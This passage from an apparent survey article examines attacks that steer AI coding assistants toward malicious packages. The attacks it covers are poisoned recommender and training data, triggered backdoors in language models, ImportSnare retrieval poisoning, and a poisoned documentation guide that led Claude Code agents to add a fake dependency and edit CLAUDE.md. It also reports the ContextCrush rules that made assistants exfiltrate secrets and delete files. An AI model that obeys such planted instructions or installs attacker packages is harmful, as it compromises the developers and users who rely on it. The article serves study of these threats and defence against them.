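No real project used the library, so the attack caused all of these hits. The recommenders' ordinary accuracy, measured as the share of projects that got at least one correct suggestion, changed by an average of only 2.6% for LibRec and 2% for CrossRec, so someone watching only accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

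These results are directly about package recommendations, but the setting favoured the attacker. The researchers put the fake projects straight into the dataset and assumed that the recommender's crawler would have collected them. The dataset was small enough that sixty fake projects made up 5% of it, and poisoning a larger one might take many more. Appearing among ten suggestions is also a weaker result than being the one package that a coding assistant names or installs.

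A second 2021 study, *Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems* by Nguyen, Di Sipio and colleagues, tested recommenders that suggest function calls instead of whole libraries. The researchers planted a fake call in the code of Android apps and concluded that all three recommenders they tried were vulnerable. They had first searched 7,076 papers from 14 leading software engineering venues and found no earlier work on the problem.

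One of the three, UP-Miner, groups calls that often occur together. According to Di Sipio, when 5% of the apps had the fake call in 40% of their methods, UP-Miner ranked the call in its top five for 7.8% of test apps. That share rose to 29.5% when 20% of the apps had the call in 60% of their methods.

The results for PAM, a recommender that estimates the most probable patterns of calls, look less convincing. When the researchers planted one call in 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the apps, with 40% of the methods affected, PAM's top-five hit ratios were 4.8%, 9.8%, 14.8% and 19.8%. The ratios would match the shares of poisoned apps this closely if PAM suggested the call only for apps that already contained it, in which case the attack never affected a clean app.

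In Di Sipio's account, the attacker first gets the malicious library into a project, then gets a developer to call its functions. The second step is often unnecessary today because a package's code can run as soon as a program imports it.

### Buying or borrowing popularity

People who build recommenders usually collect only repositories with many stars or forks, so planted projects have to look popular. An attacker can copy a well-maintained repository, add the malicious dependency, publish the copy, and use fake accounts to star and fork it.

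Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues (2025) describe a method that takes fewer resources in *SourceBroken*. They studied SourceRank, a score from the website Libraries.io that adds up 18 measures of a package's popularity and upkeep. Five of these depend on a repository address that the package's author enters and Libraries.io doesn't check. A malicious package that gives a famous project's address inherits that project's README, stars and contributors, which the researchers call URL confusion. Attackers can also control most of the other measures. For example, a package earns a point for being more than six months old, so an attacker can publish harmless code, wait, and add the malicious part later.

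URL confusion affected 4.2% of packages in an older research collection and 7.0% in a sample of 122,398 new PyPI packages. Only 210 packages in the new sample were malicious, so the 7.0% presumably includes many harmless packages with a wrong address. SourceRank was also slow to record removals, and after five months it had marked only 6 of the 210 malicious packages as removed. At its best threshold, the score separated malicious packages from harmless ones with an F1 of only 14.87%, partly because malicious packages are so rare. An F1 of 100% would mean catching every malicious package with no false alarms. SourceRank doesn't recommend anything itself, but researchers have used it to check packages that language models recommended, and a recommender that used it to select training projects would have the same weaknesses.

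Outside software, research on promoting items has focused on reducing the number of fake accounts needed. Earlier attacks typically required more than 1% of a platform's users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had an effect with 0.05%, or 500 accounts on the same site.

The attack promotes the target item through an intermediate item. Promoting the target directly is hard if it is far from what the victims like, so the attacker picks an intermediate item that the recommender could easily suggest to them. The fake accounts promote this item and also include the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two. When it suggests the intermediate item, it tends to suggest the target too. On Amazon book data, the target reached the top 20 for 1.14% of real users with 0.1% fake users, and for 0.38% with 0.05% fake users.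 The closest earlier method reached no real users in either case.

These effects are small compared with those on LibRec, although the attack used a share of fake data about a hundredth as large. The data covered books, art supplies, games and films, so nobody knows how well the method would promote a software package. The attacker needs part of the training data to build a substitute recommender and practise on it, and this would be easier to get for software because the dependency lists of open-source projects are public. Mao and colleagues don't claim that using few accounts makes the attack undetectable, since the repeated pairing of the two items can reveal it.

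*AlignPoison* (2026) applies poisoning to generative recommenders, which produce a suggestion piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The attacker must be able to query the recommender many times. The researchers tested the attack on public benchmark data, not on a live service.

### Planted code in a language model

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from its training data, and has no list of neighbouring projects for an attacker to distort. If a library often follows a certain kind of request in that data, the model becomes more likely to suggest it when answering similar requests. The models' shared tendency to recommend old, vulnerable versions probably arises this way, without any attacker.

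A simple count shows why attackers use triggers. Suppose library L is the answer to a certain kind of request in 10,000 training files, and an attacker plants 250 files in which the answer is M. If the model chose in proportion to these counts, it would name M in 250 of 10,250 cases, or 2.4%. If the planted files also contained a phrase that appeared nowhere else, M would be the only answer found with that phrase, so the model would name M whenever a request contained it. Even if 100 of the real files also contained the phrase, M's share would be 250/350, or 71%. A real model generalises between similar texts and doesn't keep such tables, but real and planted examples compete in a similar way.

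A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger. It is hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally on requests without the trigger. But the attack works only if the trigger is in the victim's request or in a file that the assistant reads. A nonsense phrase is unlikely to appear there by chance, while the name of a little-used framework could appear in exactly the projects the attacker wants to target. An attack without a trigger could reach everyone who makes the relevant request. It is most likely to succeed where few real examples exist, such as for a new or obscure task.

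Researchers first used these ideas to make code models write insecure code. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster and colleagues, 2021) poisoned code-completion models so that they suggested weak encryption settings. It also showed that the attack could target the files of a chosen project or developer. The planted files contained the insecure code in plain view, so a scanner could find them.

Later attacks hid the insecure code. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes two attacks by Aghakhani and colleagues that put insecure examples in docstrings, the descriptive text inside a program file. One of them, TrojanPuzzle, also leaves the most suspicious part of the code out of the planted files and trains the model to fill it in from words in the prompt. CodeBreaker, published in 2024, used GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that scanners would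 miss it while the flaw remained.

The trigger in such an attack can be dead code, which never runs or doesn't affect what the program does. Some researchers used dead code because poisoned code must still compile to pass as normal.

*Poison with Style* (2026) continues this work with current code models. It covers five classes of flaw, including unchecked input that lets an outsider manipulate database queries or system commands. To prepare the training samples, the researchers collected secure and vulnerable versions of real functions and sorted them with the scanner CodeQL. A model developer who ran CodeQL over the training data would presumably flag the vulnerable samples if they were left unaltered. CodeBreaker was designed to avoid this kind of detection.

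All of these attacks target security advice. They lead the model to suggest an insecure alternative, such as a weak cipher or an unchecked query, which a dependency scanner would miss. An attack on package choice would use the same method to plant a different line of code.

### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of training data they make up. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data that the attacker controls, which implied that large models should be safer because a fixed percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

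The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes at half and at double that ratio. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

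To measure this, they compared the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

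Two further experiments used behaviours closer to what an attacker might want. In one, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) so that it obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present. In both, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

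None of these experiments tested package or security advice, but the results suggest that an attacker could teach a large model to name a chosen package after a trigger without controlling much of its training data. Naming a package is a small, specific change, so teaching it may take no more examples than teaching a model to switch languages. But it may take more, because the package has to appear in working code, in many kinds of program, and in place of a library that the model is much more likely to use. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

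The figure of 250 also applies only to attacks with a trigger. Without a trigger, the planted documents compete with all the real examples, as in the counting illustration, so an attacker would probably need more of them to displace a more popular library.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison's effect instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned data did almost nothing until they added clean data.

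In their main experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training time doesn't explain the result.

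The lists hid the preference for German from readers, which works only when both models start from the same weights. The effect doesn't depend on hiding the preference this way, however. In another experiment, the poison consisted of 600 questions from a user named Michael, each answered with an outdated American bird name from an 1838 book. The trained models wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in at most 10.0% of their answers to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 clean examples with current bird names and other users, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it.

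Clarke and colleagues attribute this to whether the training data separates the name from the task. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task, such as continuing a list, so training could link the German to either. It favours the task because that is the stronger signal, and the model therefore doesn't switch to German for an ordinary chat question, which doesn't involve lists. The clean data contains the same task without German, so training links the German to the name instead. The model then answers Michael in German whatever the question is.

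They put the idea into a simple regression model. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in answers to prompts with the trigger is:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

$q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing what it associates with the task and with the trigger. For illustration, if $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q=1$) raises $L$ to 0.76. Adding any amount of unrelated clean data ($q=0$) leaves $L$ at 0.03.

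The experiments followed this pattern. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data reduced the German answers to zero. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, poisoning Qwen3-8B took about 500 poisoned examples.

For package advice, the equivalent would be planted files that pair a trigger with a malicious package. Public code would already supply the clean examples for contrast, since it contains many similar programs that use the real package. Someone could train a small model on a suspicious batch of files alone and find little wrong, yet the same batch could create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data.

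The effect may matter less in practice. The experiments mostly fine-tuned two small models, and none involved software packages. The gain from clean data is also in how far the behaviour spreads beyond the planted task. In a test with an image classifier, the researchers put a white patch on the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The patch then made the classifier read those digits as 7 almost every time, with or without clean data. For other digits, clean data raised the rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. An attacker who plants examples of ordinary programming requests wants to influence requests of the same kind, where the poison might work as well without clean data.

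The gain also reversed once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, and adding more clean data then lowered the rate. A few hundred poisoned documents in a full pretraining dataset would be far more diluted than that, so Clarke and colleagues' result applies better to fine-tuning sets.

Nobody appears to have published either kind of experiment with a package as the target. The 2025 and 2026 experiments that directly tested whether a model's choice of dependencies could be steered planted text in the model's context instead, either in retrieved documents or, as Liu and colleagues did, in an agent's skills.

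### Obstacles for the attacker

Getting planted files into the training data is the least certain part of the attack. Anyone can publish a repository, but the model's developer decides what to collect and keep. Still, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters training sets, which would be about 0.27% of the open dataset Dolma. That is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's data. Developers commonly remove near-identical documents, however, so 250 copies of one file might count as one. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, so the same amount of poison would make up a larger share, but an outsider is less likely to be able to add to them. Souly and colleagues mention hired contractors as a possible route and note that researchers have studied it less.

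The attacker then has to wait for the model's release, often for many months, and cannot check or correct the attack in the meantime. A malicious package already in the registry may be removed before then. The attacker could leave the name unregistered until models start to recommend it, which Liu and colleagues call targeted package hallucination, but someone else might register it first.

Delay matters much less for attacks that promote vulnerable versions, because an old release of a real library usually stays installable and people may find more flaws in it over time. But Sharma and colleagues found that agents often install from PyPI and npm with a command that fetches the newest release. In those cases, a poisoned preference for an old version would have no effect, though a poisoned preference for a package name would still affect what the agent installs.

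Developers can also screen the data. According to *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025), existing methods look for samples that differ statistically from the rest, or for individual tokens that seem out of place. Methods that remove tokens can damage clean code by deleting keywords, punctuation or parts of names. Unfamiliar package imports are also a poor warning sign, since legitimate programs contain many of them.

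A backdoor that survives all this must also survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Clarke and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma-3-4b-it. In most runs that updated all of the model's weights, it learned to answer Michael in German, then stopped doing so in later passes over the same data.

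Commercial models also go through extensive training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this training, and they describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one study they cite, backdoors that were planted during pretraining and made models produce gibberish survived it in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another, backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they had been added after pretraining. Safety training might also do little against a poisoned package preference, because the model has no reason to refuse a request to parse a file or draw a chart.

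## Poisoned documentation and package pages

A poisoned manual page can affect an AI tool's answers as soon as the tool's search component indexes it, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the next model's release. The attacker can also query the tool, see whether the page worked and revise it.

The page has to do two things. It must rank ahead of clean pages, so that the model receives it at all, and it must then persuade the model to name the attacker's package instead of the usual one. If $R$ means that at least one poisoned document reached the model, and the target $t$ is a package name that the model would not otherwise produce, then roughly:

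$$\Pr[t \in \mathrm{Deps}(y)] \approx \Pr[R] \times \Pr[t \in \mathrm{Deps}(y) \mid R]$$

### Getting retrieved

The search component in retrieval-augmented generation usually works on short pieces of documents. An embedding model turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the developer's request. The component then scores each piece $d$ against the request $q$ by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

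$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The model receives the $k$ highest-scoring pieces, where $k$ is often ten.

A poisoned piece therefore only has to outscore one of the best clean pieces. If the tenth-best clean piece scores 0.78, a poisoned piece that scores 0.79 enters the top ten, however many unrelated pages the collection holds. A bigger collection makes the attack harder only if it contains more good pages on the same subject.

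The attacker doesn't know what developers will ask. According to Ye and colleagues, earlier attacks on retrieval often assumed that the attacker knew the question and could write a passage for it. Their own method, ImportSnare, uses a set of real programming questions as stand-ins for the unknown ones. The attacker runs these through a retrieval model on a local machine, notes which documents about the target library it returns, and makes poisoned copies of them. In each copy, the attacker adds a short, meaningless string to the end of a line of code and adjusts the string until the copy scores as high as possible against the questions that retrieved the original. The string looks odd, but real code manuals also contain plenty of odd-looking text.

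### Persuading the model

The model's training data contains thousands of uses of the usual package and none of the attacker's. ImportSnare tries to overcome this disadvantage by adding a comment beside the import line that recommends the attacker's package as a safer or more reliable replacement. Ye and colleagues had several language models write candidate comments, translated them into other languages, and kept the version that made a small local model most likely to write the attacker's package name. The comment contains no hidden command, although the researchers liken it to an indirect prompt injection.

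They also compared ImportSnare with simpler attacks on GPT-4o mini, using twelve malicious names for Python libraries. The table shows each attack's average results over the twelve names.

| What the poisoned documents contained | Poisoned pieces among the ten retrieved | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One plain comment about security | 2.4 | 13 |
| The same comment and a ranking string made by an older method | 4.7 | 22 |
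| ImportSnare's ranking string and gibberish from a jailbreaking method | 6.2 | 2 |
| ImportSnare | 6.0 | 33 |

The third row shows that retrieval alone achieves very little. Those documents filled six of the ten places, but the model almost never followed them because their text gave it no intelligible reason to switch packages. The first row is more worrying in practice, because someone who copied a few manual pages and added one sentence about security, with no optimisation, would have succeeded about one time in eight.

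### How often ImportSnare worked

The full test covered Python, Rust and JavaScript, with 21 malicious package names and six target models besides the small local one. Ye and colleagues gave the attacker 80% of their programming questions as stand-ins for victims' questions and tested on the other 20%. The two sets didn't overlap but came from the same collections, so the stand-ins probably resembled the victims' questions more closely than they would in real life.

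This table again averages the published results, with each name counted equally.

| Model | Python, 12 names (%) | Rust, 5 names (%) | JavaScript, 4 names (%) | Highest result for one name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 17 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 39 | 8 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 41 | 8 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 32 | 4 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 68 | 12 | 96 |

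Ye and colleagues highlight success rates of 67% on GPT-4o and 51% on DeepSeek-R1. The 67% is for a single Rust package, and GPT-4o's average over all 21 names was 27%. The 51% doesn't appear in their table of results, where DeepSeek-R1's highest rate is 46.9% and its average is 16%.

Some of the individual rates also come from very few questions. The percentages for seaborn, a charting library, are all multiples of one fifteenth, and those for requests, a web library, are all multiples of one eighth. If the researchers had only 15 test questions for seaborn and 8 for requests, one more success would have raised the rates by about 7 and 12.5 points respectively. Seaborn also accounts for five of the twelve Python names.

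Names that added a reassuring word or a version number to a familiar library's name generally did well. Misspelled names mostly did worse, which Ye and colleagues attributed to the models' skill at correcting typing errors. A misspelling of requests succeeded only on GPT-4o mini, and only 12.5% of the time, but a misspelling of scikit-learn that a real attacker had once used succeeded 45% of the time on the same model and 39% on GPT-4o. The models also didn't reliably avoid suspicious names when they wrote imports. A name containing the word "malware" succeeded in 20% to 53% of cases across the six models.

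JavaScript was the hardest of the three languages to attack. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because JavaScript code can import packages in many ways, including directly from a web address. Poor retrieval of the poisoned text probably contributed too. On average, fewer than three of the ten retrieved pieces were poisoned for any JavaScript target, compared with about four to nine for Python and Rust targets, even though the researchers had poisoned a larger share of the documents for JavaScript.

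The attack is also less successful when the attacker doesn't know which embedding model the victim's search component uses. When the victim used a different model from the one on which the researchers had tuned the documents, success fell from 36% to between 1% and 30% for the data library pandas, and from 45% to between 0% and 13% for scikit-learn. Commercial systems often rerank the retrieved pieces with a second model, which Ye and colleagues expect to weaken the attack further.

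Other results suggest that the averages understate what an attacker could do. The researchers had limited computing power, so they used a three-billion-parameter model to choose their persuasive comments. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the average Python success rate on GPT-4o mini rose from 33% to 42%. Translating the test questions from English into Chinese raised the average rate on DeepSeek-V3 from 17% to 29%, and translating them into French raised it to 34%. The paper doesn't explain why the rate rose even though the search component retrieved fewer poisoned pieces.

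A developer would see little else wrong with the answer. For three Python libraries, automatic checkers found no statistically significant difference in security problems, style or errors between code the model wrote from poisoned documents and code it wrote from clean ones. The model sometimes added a comment such as "Using xx library is safer", which could alert or reassure the developer.

All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The rates are evidence that the method can work, but they are a poor guide to how current models would respond to the same documents. The researchers also ran the attack on the coding tools Copilot and Cursor, but only as demonstrations. In the published example, they altered a reference file, and Copilot then suggested code that used the malicious dependency.

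### How many documents it takes

ImportSnare's success rate started to rise once about 3% of the documents that mentioned the target library were poisoned, which was 0.01% of the whole collection. In a collection of a million documents, that would be 100 poisoned documents among about 3,300 that mention the library.

A short calculation shows why so few can matter. Suppose the search component picked ten documents at random from those that mention the library, so that the poisoned ones had no ranking advantage. With a poisoned share $p$ of 3%, the chance that at least one of the ten is poisoned would be:

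$$1-(1-p)^{k}=1-0.97^{10}\approx 0.26$$

About a quarter of requests would retrieve a poisoned document by chance, and adding a ranking string to the document raises that proportion. The risk depends on the share of documents on the same subject that are poisoned, so an obscure library with 50 pages of documentation could be much easier to target than a famous one. The study did not test that case.

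The 0.01% figure and the high success rates come from tests with different amounts of poisoned documents. Ye and colleagues tested smaller shares only for the charting library matplotlib and only on DeepSeek-V3. In their main matplotlib tests, 0.15% of the collection was poisoned, which would be 1,500 documents in a million and roughly half of those that mention the library. At that level, DeepSeek-V3 recommended the malicious replacement in 27% of tests.

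One person could realistically publish a hundred pages. But if they all recommended the same unknown package, a forum's moderators might delete them, or a search index might remove them as near-duplicates. Ye and colleagues point out that the attacker can also plant several package names and, as with poisoned training data, register only those that models start to recommend.

### A documentation service with nothing to outrank

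Some services keep one guide for each library or web service, and agents request it by name, so an attacker does not have to make a poisoned guide outrank others. One example is Context Hub, an open-source service introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Volunteers submit guides as pull requests, maintainers merge them, and agents fetch them through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

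Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, tested what would happen if a poisoned guide got in. Shmueli wrote two guides, one for connecting bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Each instructed the agent to install a made-up package and used it throughout its example code. Each also instructed the agent to add a rule to CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file for Claude Code, saying that the project requires the package.

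Shmueli ran Claude Code with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, three tiers of Anthropic's models in increasing order of size. Shmueli tested each model with two guides at four effort settings, ten times per combination, for a total of 240 runs. Each run began with a clean project directory in an isolated container, and a script then searched the resulting files for the exact package name. The table gives the number of runs, out of 40 for each model and guide, in which the script found the name.

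| What happened | Guide | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote the fake dependency into the project | Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| | Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Agent added the package to CLAUDE.md | Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| | Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Agent warned the developer | Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| | Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku wrote the fake dependency in all 80 runs and never warned about it. Sonnet wrote it in 35 of 80 runs. Opus wrote it in none of 80, though its true rate could be as high as about 4%. Sonnet wrote the dependency less often at higher effort settings, in 11 of 40 runs at the two higher settings compared with 24 of 40 at the two lower ones.

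In some runs, Sonnet warned that the package looked suspicious but added it to the project anyway. A tool that checked only for a warning would have marked those runs as safe. The warning might still help someone who reads it before installing anything, but there is no time to read it if the agent goes on to run the install command itself.

Opus never put the package in the code, but it listed it in CLAUDE.md as a project dependency in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs. Sonnet also changed CLAUDE.md more often than it wrote the dependency. The models may treat an entry in a guidance file as mere documentation, and so be less cautious about it than about an install. But the file normally goes into the project's shared history, and other developers' agents then load it as trusted guidance. Shmueli describes this spread to later sessions as proven, but the runs show only that the agent changed the file.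 None tested whether a later session acted on the new rule.

Opus warned much less about the Stripe guide than the Plaid one. Shmueli suggests this is because so many real packages exist around Stripe that one more looks plausible. The guides also differed in structure, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is correct.

The test's set-up made the attack more likely to succeed. The system prompt told the agent to always look up the documentation and to "Follow the setup steps in the documentation", and the Stripe request repeated this instruction. Many developers give instructions like these, but an agent told to treat documentation as advice might have behaved differently. Shmueli served the poisoned guides from a local disk and never submitted them to Context Hub, so the test doesn't show whether a maintainer would have accepted them. As indirect evidence, Shmueli found that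 maintainers merged documentation within hours while several security fixes sat unreviewed, and that the service didn't filter submitted content at any stage.

Shmueli also develops LAP, a competing product that builds its guides from official specifications and accepts no community text. He discloses this in the write-up and has published the records of each run. Nobody had registered the packages, so nothing malicious was installed, and the success counts cover only changes to the project's files.

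### Instructions in a trusted channel

A flaw in Context7, a larger service, shows how an outsider could get text into such a channel without a maintainer's approval. Context7 supplies current library documentation to assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, and its server has more than 8 million npm downloads. Library maintainers could attach "Custom Rules", which are notes on how an AI assistant should interpret the documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 passed these rules to assistants unchanged.

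Researchers at the security company Noma found that anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, write malicious rules for it and wait for a developer's assistant to look the library up. They named the flaw ContextCrush. In their demonstration, the rules made an assistant search for files containing secrets, send the contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and delete local files under the pretext of a clean-up.

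That demonstration didn't involve choosing a package, but a rule that can make an assistant delete files could presumably also be used to specify which dependency to install, a far less alarming request. The developer still has to look up the attacker's library. Noma's researchers noted that an attacker could inflate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible, much as attackers can with SourceRank.

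Noma reported the flaw on February 18, 2026, and Upstash, the company behind Context7, released a fix on February 23 that cleans the rules before delivering them. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. A month later, Shmueli tested Context Hub and found the same kind of weakness, still unfixed.

### Companies' own pages with unclaimed names

Documentation written in good faith can still lead an agent to a malicious package. Many websites now publish llms.txt, a short guide to the site's contents for language models. If the file mentions a package that nobody has registered, an attacker can register a malicious package under that name without editing the file.

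TechRadar's August 2026 article *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a search for such names. Researchers examined 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. On 120 of the domains (about 1.9%), one file named a package or web domain that nobody had registered. Possible reasons include typing errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and unchecked documentation written by a model.

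The researchers then registered some of the names and published harmless packages that contacted them when installed. The first contact from inside a Fortune 500 company arrived in under an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and the agent Hermes were among the tools that installed the packages.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the agents were working for real organisations and nobody had prompted them to follow a particular page. It supports the suspicion that agents also caused the steady downloads of react-codeshift, the invented package name that spread through copied instruction files. However, the number of times that agents read those pages is unknown, so a few dozen installations could be a large or a tiny share. The count also doesn't separate agents that acted alone from those whose users approved the command.

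Agents may not read llms.txt files often. The web archive Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing company Ahrefs, in which 28% of the domains published an llms.txt file and 97% of those files had never been requested. In another study, one site's logs showed no visits from the main AI companies' crawlers in two months. The installations came from a small set of prominent companies, and agents have more reason to consult those companies' documentation.

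Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* covers several hundred thousand llms.txt files. It found that 2.54% belonged to parked domains advertising themselves to agents, and that a small share of the files contained instructions for the model reading them.

### Text written to win a model's preference

Whoever publishes a package writes its README, its description and often a website about it, and a model searching for a suitable library can read all of these. The text can influence the model's recommendation simply by describing the package as exactly what the developer asked for, without hidden instructions or false statements about other projects.

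Honest developers have good reasons to do the same. *How We Got LLMs to Recommend Our Open Source Library* (Burns, 2026) explains how the makers of the c15t library made it easier for agents to find and install. They published short indexes of the documentation, offered pages in a plain text format that models read efficiently, and bundled guidance inside the package itself. Burns treats some of the evidence that this works as provisional. The difference between c15t and an attacker's library lies in what the code does. A filter that looks for instructions aimed at the model would flag little in a well-written page of this kind, and if it did flag such pages, it would block legitimate authors too.

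In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a single plain comment about security, with no ranking string, moved GPT-4o mini to an unknown package in 13% of tests, and in 29% for one library. But those comments were placed inside copied manual pages for a well-known library and told the model to replace it. A page that only promotes its own package might do worse against a library as familiar as matplotlib, and better in a new field where the model does not consistently recommend one package.

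Cryptocurrency tools are one such field, and a campaign there is the best candidate for an attack of this kind outside the laboratory. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes more than 300 versions of 60 packages that attackers published over seven months, mostly on npm. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, calls the malware PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

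The attackers used two layers of packages. The first layer served as bait: its packages offered real functions for working with cryptocurrencies, had detailed READMEs and contained no malicious code. Each listed many popular libraries as dependencies, along with one or more packages from the second layer, which stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on October 7, 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and then updated the bait to use it, so the bait kept its documentation, history and any reputation it had earned.

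A model or person who checks a package by reading its page and source will miss this attack. Everything they see about the bait package is consistent, and most of it is true. The harmful code is in one of the bait's dependencies, which the developer never chose and probably never saw.

Pezo found two cases in which AI agents had used the bait. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. On February 28, somebody added the same package to an autonomous trading agent. The project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. The package gave the attackers a way into the wallets of people who ran the agent.

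The malware and the two adoptions are well documented. Pezo infers that the attackers wrote their READMEs for AI agents, based on the number of packages and how insistently each README praised its package's abilities, but the same text would appeal to a hurried person. The co-author label also doesn't establish who chose the package, since a developer may have named it and left Claude to write the code. Pezo says the packages fooled coding agents more successfully than humans but gives no count of either. The article also recommends package-scanning tools that ReversingLabs sells.

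Pezo points out that an attacker can rehearse on the model they want to deceive, which a criminal usually can't do with a human victim. This is true whatever these attackers intended. Someone promoting a package can send the same model the same request a hundred times, changing the README between attempts, until the model picks that package. ImportSnare automates part of this process, and a patient attacker could do the rest by hand.

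AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in July 2026 and updated in August, reports that attackers release useful packages and maintain them for weeks or months before adding anything harmful. Poor English and thin documentation used to make many malicious packages easy to spot. Attackers can now generate fluent manuals, believable commit histories and invented maintainers, which removes those signs for both human and AI readers.

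The report contains no case in which such text led an assistant to recommend a package, though. In the largest incidents it describes, attackers instead deceived the maintainers of debug, chalk and axios, three very popular JavaScript packages, and published malicious updates under the real names. The debug and chalk updates reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to figures from the security company Wiz that AWS cites. An assistant that recommended those packages during that time would have been giving its usual advice, with no poisoned page involved.

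## Poisoned instruction files and assistant memory

A poisoned manual page affects an answer only if the search component retrieves it for that request, but a coding assistant loads an instruction file without a search. Claude Code, for example, loads the project's CLAUDE.md in every session, so text planted there reaches the model whatever the developer asks for. In the formula for poisoned documents, the retrieval probability $\Pr[R]$ becomes 1, and the attack's success depends only on whether the model follows the text.

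A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions for one kind of task. The agent loads the instructions when it uses the skill, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). A poisoned skill for web requests would therefore affect each task in which the agent uses it, while a poisoned CLAUDE.md could affect every task in the project.

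Repetition makes even a weak attack dangerous. If the planted text makes the model recommend the attacker's package in a share $a$ of relevant requests, the chance that this happens at least once in $n$ requests is:

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

For $a=7.14\%$, one of the lower rates in the experiments below, 20 requests give about a 77% chance of at least one success. This estimate assumes the requests are independent, which is too simple because a model that ignores the text once may also ignore it in similar requests. But the attacker needs only one success per project, since an accepted package stays in the manifest.

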